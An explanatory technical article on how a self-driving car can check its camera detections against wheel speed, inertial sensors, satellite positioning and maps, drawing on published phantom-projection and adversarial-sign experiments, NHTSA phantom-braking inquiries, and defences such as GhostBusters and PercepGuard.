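# Checking what a self-driving car's camera sees against its speed, its position and its maps

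## What a camera measures and what it cannot tell

Many cars have a forward-facing camera and software that looks for vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and traffic signs. In a driver-assistance system, the software uses what it detects to warn the driver, or to brake and steer while the driver keeps watch. In a driverless car, it uses what it detects to do all the driving, and nobody in the car has to watch the road. The car that carries the sensors and makes the decisions is called the *ego-vehicle*, to distinguish it from the other cars in the images.

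A detection can be wrong by accident or because someone deliberately caused the error. Experiments on production cars have shown that a detector may mistake a figure projected onto the road, or a sign shown briefly on a roadside screen, for a real one. But the car also has information that doesn't come from the camera: wheel rotation, inertial sensor readings, satellite positioning, stored maps and traffic reports. Any of these sources becomes a *reference* when the software checks a detection against it. How much a reference adds to the trust a detection deserves depends partly on how the reference goes wrong and who can falsify it.

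### From image to track

A camera produces a grid of pixels many times a second. A detector, usually a neural network, draws a *bounding box* (an upright rectangle) around each object it finds and gives it a class, such as "car" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. A second program, the tracker, links boxes in successive frames that seem to show the same object. The linked boxes form a *track*, which the software uses to estimate how the object moves.

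*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, describes the usual processing steps. Perception finds objects and localization works out where the car is, then tracking and prediction follow, and planning picks a manoeuvre. The middle steps matter most for a fake object. A false box in one frame is usually dropped at the tracking step, because the tracker needs several before it starts a track. Once a track exists, though, the tracker can bridge frames in which the detector misses the fake, so an attack that works only some of the time may still produce a steady false object. The survey leaves out cars in which a single network goes from images to driving commands, a design that may have no separate detection to test.

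### Bearing and size without distance

The standard model of a camera is a pinhole. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* forms an image of height

*h* = *fH* / *Z*

where *f* is the focal length expressed in pixels. With *f* at 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall and 30 m away fills 50 pixels. A 15 cm model of the same car at 3 m also fills 50, and so does a 6 m picture of it on a wall 120 m off. The image fixes the ratio of size to distance and leaves both open.

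A camera measures direction much better than distance. An object whose image lies *x* pixels to the side of the image centre has a bearing of arctan(*x*/*f*), where *f* is the focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, an offset of 100 pixels means a bearing of 5.7°, whatever the object's size. One image therefore gives an object's bearing and apparent size, but the software needs a real-world length from another source to turn these into metres. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Reddy and Liu, 2026) calls this need the single camera's one fundamental weakness.

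One way to get that length is to assume the size of the object. Early single-camera cruise control assumed a width for the vehicle ahead, and *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, by Stein, Mano and Shashua, works out how the imaging geometry limits the accuracy of distance and closing speed. Reddy and Liu point out that vehicle widths differ by tens of per cent between a motorcycle and a box truck, and any percentage error in the assumed width produces the same percentage error in distance. They measure the characters on the number plate instead. US states set the height of these characters at values from 63 to 72 mm, so a calculation that uses the national average can be wrong by up to about 12%. Measurement error adds to this. The relative error in distance equals the relative error in pixel height, so an error of half a pixel on a character 26 pixels tall changes the distance by 1.9%,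 and the percentage grows as the object recedes and its image shrinks.

Distance can also be calculated from the camera's height above the road. If the ground is flat and the camera is at a known height *Y*, an object that touches the road *y* pixels below the horizon is at distance *Z* = *fY*/*y*. This calculation doesn't require the object's size, but it does depend on the camera's pitch, which changes with braking and road slopes. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, an object 30 m away meets the road 50 pixels below the horizon. An uncorrected tilt of 2° shifts that contact point by 35 pixels, so the formula gives about 18 m or about 100 m, depending on the direction of the tilt. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) gives a smaller error for the same tilt, above 10% at typical following distances.

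Neural networks that estimate depth from one image learn some mixture of these cues, and it is not obvious which. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, pasted cars into road photographs and varied each car's size and vertical position separately. The network they tested, MonoDepth, relied on vertical position, and its distance estimate did not change when only the size did. It also corrected for only part of a change in camera pitch, so its estimated distances to obstacles shifted when the camera tilted. Newer networks may use the cues differently. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, compared photographs of a table with and without objects on it, and the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 out of 11 models. The objects added texture and shape as well as familiar sizes, so the comparison does not show which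 of these helped.

The newer networks' remaining errors are mostly in scale. Jiang and colleagues ran the 11 models on 4,406 images of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes and counted an image as failed when fewer than half its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The best model failed on 7.7% of images. Of all the failures, 78.8% had the shape of the scene right and only the scale wrong. Scale is hard to judge because the same photograph of a blank wall, for example, could show a wall 1 m away or 5 m away.

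Some road scenes are harder than others. On KITTI, a long-established set of road images, one leading model failed on only 0.3% of pictures when it had the camera's true focal length. *UniMetric* (2026), however, tested nine models that reconstruct the 3D geometry of a scene, and on driving and roadside images eight of them placed at most 0.5% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. For one of these models, correcting a single scale factor cut the average relative error on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, from 0.979 to 0.087, so most of its error was in the overall scale of the scene.

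Single-image depth estimates get worse with distance. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, compared three single-image models with laser measurements that reach beyond 400 m. The model that did best at short range put 81% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the laser measurement up to 100 m, 11% between 100 and 200 m, and none beyond 200 m.

A single camera can measure the time to contact with an object without knowing any length. As the car approaches, the object's image grows, and dividing the image size by its rate of growth gives the time to contact, because *H* and *f* cancel. *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, by Dagan, Mano and colleagues, describes a warning system built on this. A box that grows from 50 to 51 pixels in a tenth of a second means contact in about five seconds. The object could be a car 30 m away closing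 at 6 m/s, or a model car 3 m away closing at 0.6 m/s. To distinguish them, the software needs a speed from a source other than the image.

### Relative and absolute measurements

Distance, bearing, closing speed and time to contact are all *relative measurements*: the ego-vehicle is the origin. An *absolute measurement* states a quantity in a frame that does not move with the ego-vehicle, such as the road surface or the Earth. For speed along the line of travel, the step from one to the other is a subtraction:

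ground speed of the object = speed of the ego-vehicle − closing speed

The speed of an object ahead is the self-driving car's own speed minus the closing speed, with an opening speed counted as a negative closing speed. If the self-driving car is travelling at 25 m/s, a closing speed of 5 m/s means a car ahead doing 20 m/s, 25 m/s means something standing still, 40 m/s means oncoming traffic at 15 m/s, and an opening speed of 3 m/s means a car ahead doing 28 m/s.

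The result contains the errors of both inputs. A camera gets closing speed from the change in its own distance estimates, so if those are 20% too long, the closing speed is 20% too high. At 25 m/s, that makes a parked car seem to approach at 5 m/s. Radar measures closing speed directly, and Scale AI lists the speed accuracy of the radars used for the nuScenes dataset as ±0.1 km/h. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *nuScenes Dataset*, the speeds stored with the data already have the car's own motion removed. Any error in the car's own speed therefore affects them too. At 25 m/s, a 1% error in that speed gives a parked car a speed of 0.25 m/s, about nine times the radar's stated tolerance.

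Measurements also differ in how absolute they are. A wheel sensor measures speed relative to the road, but not where the road is. *Dead reckoning* adds up such measurements from a known starting position, so any error in that position carries over, and more error builds up as the car travels. Satellite positioning locates the car on the Earth directly. A map entry gives absolute coordinates, but a surveyor recorded it in the past, so a sign on the map may no longer be there.

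### The references

Wheel speed sensors count fractions of a turn at each wheel, every 20 milliseconds in the test car that Stenborg and Hammarstrand used in *Using a single band GNSS receiver to improve relative positioning*. The software multiplies the rate of rotation by an assumed wheel radius to get speed. A worn or underinflated tyre has a smaller radius, so the calculated speed is too high. Stenborg and Hammarstrand estimate a slowly changing correction factor for this while the car drives. The difference between left and right wheel speeds also gives the car's rate of turn.

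An **inertial measurement unit**, or IMU, contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rate of turn. It works in tunnels and in any weather, and the gyroscopes in the same test car also gave a reading every 20 milliseconds. Each gyroscope has a small bias that drifts, and dead reckoning accumulates it first into an error in heading and then into an error in sideways position. At 20 m/s, a leftover bias of 0.01° per second puts the position 17 cm off after 10 seconds and 1.6 m off after 30. When Stenborg and Hammarstrand used only wheel speeds and gyroscopes on the road, the sideways error also grew faster than in proportion to time, and without limit. *Odometry* is the general word for estimates of how far and in what direction a car has moved, whether from wheels, inertial sensors or images.

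**Satellite positioning** (GNSS, such as the American GPS) computes a position from the travel time of signals from several satellites. The receiver in that study gave measurements once a second. Unlike dead reckoning, satellite positioning has an error that does not grow with time, but tunnels, tall buildings and the atmosphere all make it less accurate. Remes (2022), in *Analysing the effects of sensor fusion, maps and trust models*, writes that a receiver often needs help from other sensors to be accurate to within a metre, unless it is a high-end one. Stenborg and Hammarstrand found ordinary satellite positions too coarse for automated driving. They did much better by using the signal's carrier wave to measure movement between readings, which kept the sideways error usable for about 10 seconds. They drove on open arterial roads with a better antenna than a production car would have, so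 that figure is somewhat optimistic.

**An HD map** records the positions of lanes, signs and traffic lights to within centimetres or decimetres. Schwarzkopf and colleagues mapped 60 km² of German cities this way. Their maps assign each lane line and road edge one of 29 types, link every sign and light to the lanes it governs, and are accurate enough for these features to land on the right pixels when projected into the camera image. The work took more than 10,000 hours of annotation and review, which helps to explain why many cars drive without an HD map. A car that has one can look up an entry whenever it knows its own position. The typical error is that an entry is out of date.

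A speed-limit map is far simpler and covers far more road. It stores a limit for each stretch and direction, sometimes with the hours or vehicle types the limit applies to. It tends to be wrong at roadworks, at variable signs, and where a new sign has gone up since the last update.

**Live traffic data** gives average speeds, closures and reported incidents for stretches of road, mostly pooled from phones and connected cars. It lags by minutes and doesn't show individual vehicles.

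### Fakes, checks and how to score them

A *spoofed object* is something that someone has set up so that the car detects it as a real road user, obstacle, lane or sign. A *phantom* is a spoofed object with no depth, such as a projection or an image on a screen. A *consistency check* tests whether a detection agrees with what a reference predicts. The check usually produces a number, such as the distance in metres between the object's detected and predicted positions, and flags the detection when the number passes a threshold.

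The check's *true positive rate* is the share of fakes it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of genuine detections it flags. A threshold that catches more fakes usually flags more genuine detections too. Researchers often plot the two rates against each other across thresholds and report the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The rates can differ greatly depending on whether they are calculated over single frames or whole tracks, since one object can appear in hundreds of frames.

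Because fakes are rare, even a low false positive rate can mean that most flagged objects are real. Suppose one detection in 10,000 is a fake, and a check flags 99% of fakes and 1% of genuine objects. In a million detections, it would flag 99 fakes and about 10,000 real cars, people and signs, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged objects would be fake. A car that ignored everything the check flagged would avoid braking for most fakes, but it would also ignore real pedestrians.

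Published rates also depend on who made the fakes. An *adaptive attacker* knows the check and shapes the fake to pass it, so a true positive rate measured on fakes made without regard to the check is a poor guide to how well it catches such an attacker. The references also differ in how easily an attacker can fake them, which accuracy figures do not capture. Someone at the roadside controls much of what the camera sees but cannot turn the car's wheels to fake its speed. A radio transmitter can imitate the satellite signals that give the car its position (*GNSS spoofing*). Map entries and traffic reports come partly from the public, so a false report can enter by the same route as a true one.

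## How measurements relative to the car mislead it

A driver-assistance system that judges a traffic sign only by how it looks from the car will accept a good picture of a sign as real. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel tested this on commercial products, first a device that only warns the driver and then a Tesla that brakes by itself.

### A speed sign projected from a drone

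The Mobileye 630 PRO is an add-on unit with a camera behind the windscreen and a small display that shows warnings and the speed limits it reads. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) fitted one to a Renault Captur and drove through a town while a drone with a small projector showed the camera a false speed sign. The display changed to 90 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit. The unit cannot control the car, so the error could have affected the driving only if the driver believed it.

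The researchers then drove towards a projection screen at about 25 km/h and changed one property of the sign at a time. Colour made no difference, and the unit read even a black-and-white sign. But it ignored a speed limit placed inside any of seven wrong shapes, including a triangle, a hexagon and a star. It missed signs less than 16 cm across and read larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 m away. The projection had to last at least 100 milliseconds, probably because of the camera's frame rate. The trick worked at all hours, and best in the evening and at night.

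Pinhole geometry explains the size result. At 5 m, a 16 cm sign fills as much of the image as a 60 cm sign at 19 m, and the unit evidently had no test to tell them apart. It also did not wait to check how the image changed as the car approached. At 25 km/h, a car moves only 0.7 m in 100 milliseconds.

The researchers also projected numbers that speed signs don't carry. The unit ignored 27, 43 and 200, but it displayed 69 as 60, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110. It seems to match signs to a list of known limits, so an absurd number can produce a believable reading. A later check that receives only the "110" can't detect that the number on the sign was absurd.

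### Phantoms lasting a fraction of a second

The next experiments, reported in *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020), used the same Mobileye unit and two hardware versions of the Tesla Model X. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems. The paper calls its fakes "split-second phantoms" because some appeared too briefly for a driver to notice.

*Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks*, a later article by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2023), describes the Tesla tests more fully. On a closed road, the team projected an image of a pedestrian onto the asphalt and drove the car towards it with the cruise control set at 18 mph (29 km/h). The car treated the image as an obstacle and automatically braked to 14 mph (23 km/h).

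To find out how long a phantom must last to be detected, researchers set up a white screen 2 m in front of the car and projected a stop sign onto it for periods from 41 milliseconds to one second. The car detected every sign shown for longer than 416 milliseconds. It detected shorter ones only some of the time, but an attacker who puts the sign in a looping advertisement can try again with each passing car.

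*Demo* describes a billboard test on a university road, in which Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues put a stop sign into the corner of an ordinary fast-food advertisement for 500 milliseconds and played it on a 42-inch television in the middle of the road. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, detected the sign and stopped the car. On the project's web page, Nassi and colleagues give a shorter time, 125 milliseconds, for a stop sign in a billboard advertisement. False lane markings projected from a drone also guided Autopilot into the opposite lane, according to a JNS press report, *Israeli cyber experts manage to fool autonomous vehicle systems with phantom images*.

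The pedestrian and billboard tests were demonstrations at low speed on closed roads, so they show that the car could react this way but not how often it would. In the Tesla tests, the error got through every step and the car braked. That answers a common objection to such work, raised in Zhang and colleagues' survey, that fooling one component doesn't guarantee harm because later steps may filter out the error. The Mobileye tests don't answer it, because the unit can't brake the car.

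### Why the car believed the picture

The Model X also had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, which cannot detect a figure projected onto asphalt. The car acted on the camera's detection of a pedestrian even though the other sensors had no matching object. Nassi and colleagues think this is probably a "better safe than sorry" policy, which they inferred from the car's behaviour without seeing Tesla's code. Such a policy would make sense, because a rule that let radar override the camera would also discard any real pedestrian the radar missed, which is a much worse mistake than braking for a projected image.

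This explanation fits the pedestrian better than the stop sign. A television is solid and flat like a real sign, so a depth sensor would have found something where the sign appeared to be, and depth sensors cannot read signs. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) note in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* that cameras are often the only source of information for signs, lane markings and traffic lights, so the car may have no disagreement between sensors to settle for these detections.

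The researchers also described a wider problem, which they called the *validation gap*. According to a press release reprinted by the trade publication Power Systems Design, self-driving cars are already on the road, but the radio links that would let them exchange information with other cars and roadside equipment have lagged behind. A car therefore relies only on its own sensors and has no outside source to confirm what it perceives. Nassi and colleagues expect such links to reduce the opportunities for phantom attacks but not end them.

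A car can close part of this gap without a radio link to nearby cars by using its wheel speed and a stored map as references. Neither visibly affected the decisions of the Mobileye unit and the Teslas. The Mobileye unit, for instance, accepted a 90 km/h limit on a street where any record of local limits would have shown 30 km/h.

### Braking with no attacker

Cars also brake for obstacles that don't exist. In 2021, owners of recent Teslas began to complain of "phantom braking", in which their cars slowed sharply on clear motorways. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 16 February 2022. The opening notice, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022), lists 354 complaints in nine months and an estimated 416,000 cars involved, all Model 3 and Model Y from 2021 and 2022.

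The regulator closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the inquiry covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, most of which had been sent to Tesla. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with no vehicle visible ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and NHTSA found no collisions.

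In the closing document, NHTSA says that many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road. A shadow, like a projected figure, has an outline but no depth, although NHTSA does not say that shadows caused the braking. It also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. The timing does not establish a cause, but it is what one would expect if radar had been suppressing some false detections. The 2020 tests show that radar did not suppress them all.

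Only three reports came in during the first half of 2026, after 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Tesla had changed the software in February and March 2022 to address the problem, which may explain much of the fall. But complaints are a rough measure, and NHTSA noted that they rose and fell with publicity, including news of its own inquiry. It closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said it had not concluded that no defect exists.

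A second NHTSA inquiry concerns the opposite error. EcoloAuto's *L'enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that on 18 March 2026 the agency moved its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software to the stage that usually comes before a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare or other poor visibility may have degraded the cameras. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Any check that discards doubtful detections has to be weighed against this kind of failure, because poor visibility makes detections of real vehicles doubtful too.

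### Newer cars and models

The 2019 and 2020 experiments used hardware that is now old. Tesla's newer cars use only cameras, so a conflict between camera and radar readings cannot arise in the same form. Repeating the projected-pedestrian test on a current car would show whether it still reacts to the projection, but newer work has concentrated on signs.

The best evidence on production cars comes from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its method uses an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that sign detectors classify as a particular sign. The pictures succeeded 97% of the time against the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands, in tests with two types of sign. In physical tests at varied distances and angles and in varied lighting,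 the average success rate was 83.3%. In a simulator, the pictures triggered a needless emergency stop in every run.

So cars still accept false signs, and the fakes no longer need to look like signs to a human. But the 97% result covers only two brands, and the emergency stops happened in simulation. Attackers can also tamper with how genuine signs are read. Kühr and colleagues made 12 image-classification models misread real signs by adding infrared light that people cannot see, though they did not test cars.

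### Telling phantoms apart with the camera alone

In 2020, Nassi and colleagues also proposed a defence that needs only the camera. When a sign detector reports a sign, their program, GhostBusters, cuts out that part of the image and passes it to four small neural networks. The first checks whether a sign belongs in the surroundings, with the sign masked. The second checks the surface for a texture, such as brick or leaves, showing through. The third checks the brightness, because a projected sign tends to give off more light than a painted one. The fourth uses how points in the scene shift between frames, which depends on their depth. A fifth network combines the four results to decide whether the sign is real.

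GhostBusters flagged 99.4% of the phantoms and none of the genuine signs. A single network trained for the same job flagged 97.6% of the phantoms and also no genuine signs. When the researchers put GhostBusters behind seven existing sign detectors, the share of phantoms that got through fell from around 90% to less than 1% on average. Each sign took 1.2 milliseconds to check on a desktop graphics card.

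The researchers set the threshold so that no genuine sign would be flagged, so the false positive rate of zero is as much a result of that choice as a finding. The test set held 5,108 images, including phantoms. Even if all of them had been genuine, zero false positives would still be consistent with a true rate of about 0.06%, or nearly 600 in a million detections.

The data were also narrow. The genuine signs came from city streets at night, the phantoms from projections onto nine surfaces, and the test images from the same two collections as the training images. It is unknown how the program would do on a new surface, in daylight or in rain. Electronic speed signs would be hard for the brightness network because they are genuine but emit light. The test covered only signs, although the Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian.

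Nassi and colleagues considered an adaptive attacker. They tried eight standard methods of fooling neural networks, with full access to the networks, and the committee of four was more accurate than any one member by over 50% on average. They argue that the projection surface limits the attacker. A smooth wall avoids the brick texture but is an odd place for a sign, and a car's headlights wash out a projection in front of it. These arguments hold for projected images, but a printed sign has an ordinary surface and ordinary brightness, so two of the four networks have nothing unusual to detect. The depth network also has little evidence to use, because real signs are flat.

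### What betrays a fake

The experiments use quite different fakes, so it helps to sort them by the property that reveals each one as fake. The same fake can be wrong in several ways.

| What is wrong | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A 16 cm speed sign that the Mobileye unit read as real | The car's speed, which shows how far it moved while the image grew |
| Depth | A pedestrian projected onto the road | A depth sensor, or the way the image shifts as the car moves |
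| Motion | A sign-like picture on the back of a lorry, or a sign that vanishes before the car reaches it | Wheel speed and inertial sensors |
| Place | Lane markings that lead into oncoming traffic | The car's position and a map of the road layout |
| Value | 90 km/h on a 30 km/h street | A speed-limit map, or the speed of other traffic |
| Nothing | A full-size printed sign on a post where a sign could well stand | At best, a current record of which signs exist |

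A single image can sometimes reveal a wrong depth. If the camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, the head of a standing 1.75 m adult appears above the horizon at any distance, while a figure lying on the road appears entirely below it. This check is less reliable when the camera tilts, as are distance estimates from camera height.

A sign fixed to the ground should stay in one place while the car drives past it. Ma and colleagues mention that their pictures could appear on the rear panels of vehicles or the clothes of pedestrians, where the "sign" would move over the ground. A split-second phantom also behaves unlike a fixed sign, because it disappears while the car is still approaching. But a passing lorry can hide a real sign too, so disappearance alone is weak evidence that a sign is fake.

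An adaptive attacker can remove most of these flaws with some effort. Nassi and colleagues concede in *MobilBye* that depth sensors would defeat a projection, but that someone could build a solid sign instead. A full-size sign fixed to the ground has the right size, depth and motion. Its location and value are harder to get right, because a false sign does harm only if it gives the car different information from the genuine signs. A fake 30 km/h sign on a 30 km/h street changes nothing. Maps are therefore a promising reference for signs, and the 2019 paper already suggested checking signs against a shared database. However, an out-of-date map would also contradict a genuine new sign.

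Pedestrians and vehicles can't be checked this way, because they can be almost anywhere on a road, no map lists them, and no legal value is attached to them. The car can only check their size, depth and motion. A stationary life-size dummy would pass all three tests, but it is a solid object in the road, so the car should brake for it.

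## Using the car's own speed to test an object's size, distance and motion

The growth of an object's image gives the time to contact, but not the object's distance or size. The software can work these out from the distance the car has covered between two images, which is the car's speed multiplied by the time between them.

### Distance and size from a growing image

Take a sign that stands still beside a straight road. In one image it is *h*₁ pixels tall. The car then drives *d* metres towards it, and in a second image it is *h*₂ pixels tall. In the pinhole model, image height times distance equals *fH*, which is the same for both images, so

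*h*₁*Z*₁ = *h*₂*Z*₂

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the sign's distances at the two moments. Because the sign hasn't moved, *Z*₁ = *Z*₂ + *d*. Putting this into the first equation gives the present distance, and the pinhole model then gives the true height:

*Z*₂ = *d* · *h*₁ / (*h*₂ − *h*₁)

*H* = *h*₂*Z*₂ / *f*

Griffin and Corso (2021), in *Depth from Camera Motion and Object Detection*, derive an equivalent formula for any camera that moves by a known amount, such as one on a robot arm or a car. The formula gives an object's distance without using the focal length or assuming the object's size. Only calculating the object's height requires the focal length, which the carmaker knows.

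Suppose *f* is 1,200 pixels and the car covers 20 m in one second, which is 72 km/h. A sign whose image grows from 22.5 to 45 pixels in that second is now 20 × 22.5 / 22.5 = 20 m away, and its height is 45 × 20 / 1,200 = 0.75 m, a plausible size for a road sign. An object whose image grows from 9 to 18 pixels is also 20 m away, since its image has doubled, but it is only 0.3 m tall. Software that assumed a height of 0.75 m would have interpreted the 18-pixel image as a standard sign 50 m away. But a 0.75 m sign at that distance would have been 70 m away a second earlier, and its image would have grown from 12.9 pixels, not 9.

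The formula also assumes that the whole object is at one distance from the camera. This is not true of a figure projected flat onto the road, whose far end is further away than its near end. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the figure is 1.75 m long. As the car drives from 10 m to 5 m from the near end, the image doubles in width, but its height grows about three and a half times, from 27 to 93 pixels. For an upright object, the formula gives the same distance from the width as from the height, but here it gives 5 m from the width and 2 m from the height, which would make the figure 16 cm tall.

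### How far the car has to travel first

The formula is most sensitive to errors in the boxes when the car has moved only a little or the object is far away. The two heights are then nearly equal, so a small error in either box changes *h*₂ − *h*₁ by a large percentage. The table shows the range of results for the same 1,200-pixel camera when one box is half a pixel too tall and the other half a pixel too short.

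| Object | Distance driven between images | True distance now | Calculated distance | Calculated height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m sign | 20 m | 20 m | 19 to 21 m | 0.71 to 0.79 m |
| 0.30 m image | 20 m | 20 m | 17 to 24 m | 0.26 to 0.35 m |
| 0.75 m sign | 2 m | 20 m | 16 to 27 m | 0.60 to 0.99 m |
| 0.75 m sign | 20 m | 80 m | 52 to 152 m | 0.51 to 1.36 m |
| 0.16 m sign | 0.7 m | 10 m | 5 to 50 m | 0.09 to 0.79 m |

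The last row uses the smallest sign that the Mobileye unit read and the 0.7 m that the car travelled in the shortest time the unit needed to see a sign. That distance is too short to distinguish a 16 cm sign from a full-size one. If the software waited until the car had driven 10 m towards the sign, the same half-pixel errors would give an estimated height of 14 to 18 cm. The wait would take 1.4 seconds at 25 km/h, and the car would also be slower to accept every genuine sign.

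Using more than two images reduces the error. Griffin and Corso fitted their formula to ten images at once and tested it in simulation. With perfect inputs, the distances were exact. The average distance error was 4.5% when they added errors to the camera's movement, and 21.6% when they added errors to the boxes, including an occasional box around the wrong object. They simulated a robot's camera within about a metre of small objects and chose how much error to add, so these figures don't apply to a car. On a separate set of driving data, the formula's average error was 33.3%, and that of a neural network they trained for the same task was 24.8%. An error of a third is small enough to distinguish a 0.3 m image from a 0.75 m sign, but too large to distinguish a 0.6 m image from that sign.

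### Errors in the speed

An error in the car's speed usually matters less than an error in the boxes. Distance and height are both proportional to *d*, so a speed that is 1% too high makes both 1% too large. The sign at 20 m appears to be at 20.2 m, and its height is calculated as 0.76 m instead of 0.75 m. For the 0.3 m image to pass as a 0.75 m sign, the measured speed would have to be 2.5 times the true speed.

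Tyres cause errors of a few per cent at most in the calculated speed. Losing 6 mm of tread from a tyre with a radius of 320 mm makes the speed about 2% too high. A larger replacement tyre makes it too low unless someone updates the car's settings. Both errors change slowly enough for the software to correct them.

Wheel slip can cause a larger error, and it comes without warning. When a car brakes hard on a wet road, its wheels can turn more slowly than the car is moving. If they turn 15% too slowly, an object at 20 m appears to be at 17 m, and a 0.75 m sign seems to be 0.64 m tall. Drivers often brake hard because something has appeared ahead, so the measured speed may be least accurate when the car most needs to check a detection. For a few seconds, the car can use accelerometers to estimate its speed instead.

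The formula doesn't work when the car is stopped. The car has not moved between the two images, so the image heights are equal and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. A car waiting at a junction therefore can't use its speed to measure a sign on the other side, though a fake can do little to a stopped car except keep it waiting or cause it to move off.

In a bend, *d* has to be the part of the car's movement that points along the camera's line of sight, and calculating it requires the rate of turn as well as the speed. Inertial sensors measure the rate of turn, and they also allow a wider test that predicts how every stationary point in the scene should move in the image.

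### Objects that move

The formula works only for objects that stand still. If the object may be moving, the images alone can't determine both its size and its speed. The image that grew from 9 to 18 pixels could be a 0.3 m picture that stands still, or a 0.75 m sign that was 100 m away and is now 50 m away. The car covered only 20 m of that 50 m difference, so the sign would have to be moving towards it at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. Neither the size in the first case nor the speed in the second is believable for a road sign, so the software can reject the detection without knowing which case is true.

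The software uses the object's class to decide which unknown to solve for. Signs don't move, so it can calculate a sign's size from the car's own speed. Adults and cars vary in size only within limits, so it can assume a range of sizes for a pedestrian or a vehicle and calculate a range of speeds.

The test doesn't need an object's real size if its image stays the same size, because the object must then be staying at the same distance. If the car is doing 72 km/h and the image of a "pedestrian" ahead doesn't grow, the "pedestrian" must also be doing 72 km/h. For a person 1.75 m tall whose image is 90 pixels high, half-pixel errors change the calculated speed by only about 1 km/h over one second. If the person were standing still, the image would have grown from about 48 to 90 pixels in that second. A 1% error in the car's own speed changes the result by 0.7 km/h, which matters for deciding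 whether a car ahead is parked or creeping forward, but not for deciding whether a pedestrian can be travelling at motorway speed.

### PercepGuard

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023) presents a check based on this idea. The program, PercepGuard, looks for attacks that make a detector give a real object the wrong class. The researchers use the example of a detector that mistakes a car for a person, because the car behind might then brake hard on a motorway.

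PercepGuard is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. It predicts what kind of object the camera is seeing from the object's track alone, meaning the position, height and width of its box in each frame, without calculating sizes or speeds. If its prediction differs from the detector's, PercepGuard raises an alarm. The method can work because people and cars leave different tracks. A person's box is usually tall and narrow and drifts towards the edge of the image as the self-driving car passes, while the box of a car ahead is wider and tends to stay near the centre.

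The researchers trained and tested the network on BDD100K, a public collection of real driving videos from the United States. They used 1,400 40-second videos for training and 200 for testing, and picked out about 5,000 bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. With no attack, PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of the objects. It needed four or five frames to reach this accuracy, which Man and colleagues put at 0.17 seconds for a camera that takes 30 frames a second. But the videos contain only five frames a second, so the network had seen most of a second of movement.

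They then simulated attacks by digitally adding patterned patches to the cars in the videos to make the detector report a person. Against attackers who did not know about the check, PercepGuard flagged at least 99.6% of the successful misclassifications. Against adaptive attackers, who knew all its details, it flagged 98.7% with small patches and 85.7% with the largest, which could cover the whole back of most cars in the videos.

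The adaptive patches worked by changing the shape of the box as well as the class. Man and colleagues give the example of two cars following each other at 30 mph (48 km/h). The patch makes the box around the front car tall and narrow, like a person's, and the box stays about the same size because the cars keep their distance. A pedestrian in front of a stopped car would produce a similar track. The two cases differ only in whether the car behind is moving, which the track doesn't show.

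### Adding the car's speed

BDD100K was unsuitable for this step, so the researchers made a second dataset in Carla, a driving simulator. It has 1,000 videos, each 200 seconds long, with the car's own speed and the relative speed of each object recorded in every frame. They added random noise to both speeds to imitate sensor errors, then trained the network on the noisy speeds together with the boxes. Against adaptive attackers with the largest patches, the new network flagged 99.35% of the fakes.

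Man and colleagues present this as a rise from 85.6% to 99%, but some of the rise may come from the change of dataset. The lower figure comes from real video without speeds, and the higher one from simulated video with speeds. Man and colleagues do not report how a network without speeds performs against adaptive attackers in Carla.

Another experiment, run entirely in Carla, gives better evidence that the car's own speed matters. The attacker in this experiment could falsify data from other sensors as well as the camera.

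| What the attacker falsifies | Share of fakes flagged | Share of all attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar, which supplies the relative speed | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and wheel-speed sensors | 85.26% | 13.33% |
| All three | 72.74% | 24.76% |

Falsifying the relative speed made little difference because, according to Man and colleagues, the network can already infer it from changes in the size of the box. The boxes contain no information about the car's speed over the ground, so the network relies much more on that input. With all three inputs false, PercepGuard did worse than the version without speeds had done on real video. Each extra input gives an attacker another one to falsify, although an attacker would have to falsify all three at once.

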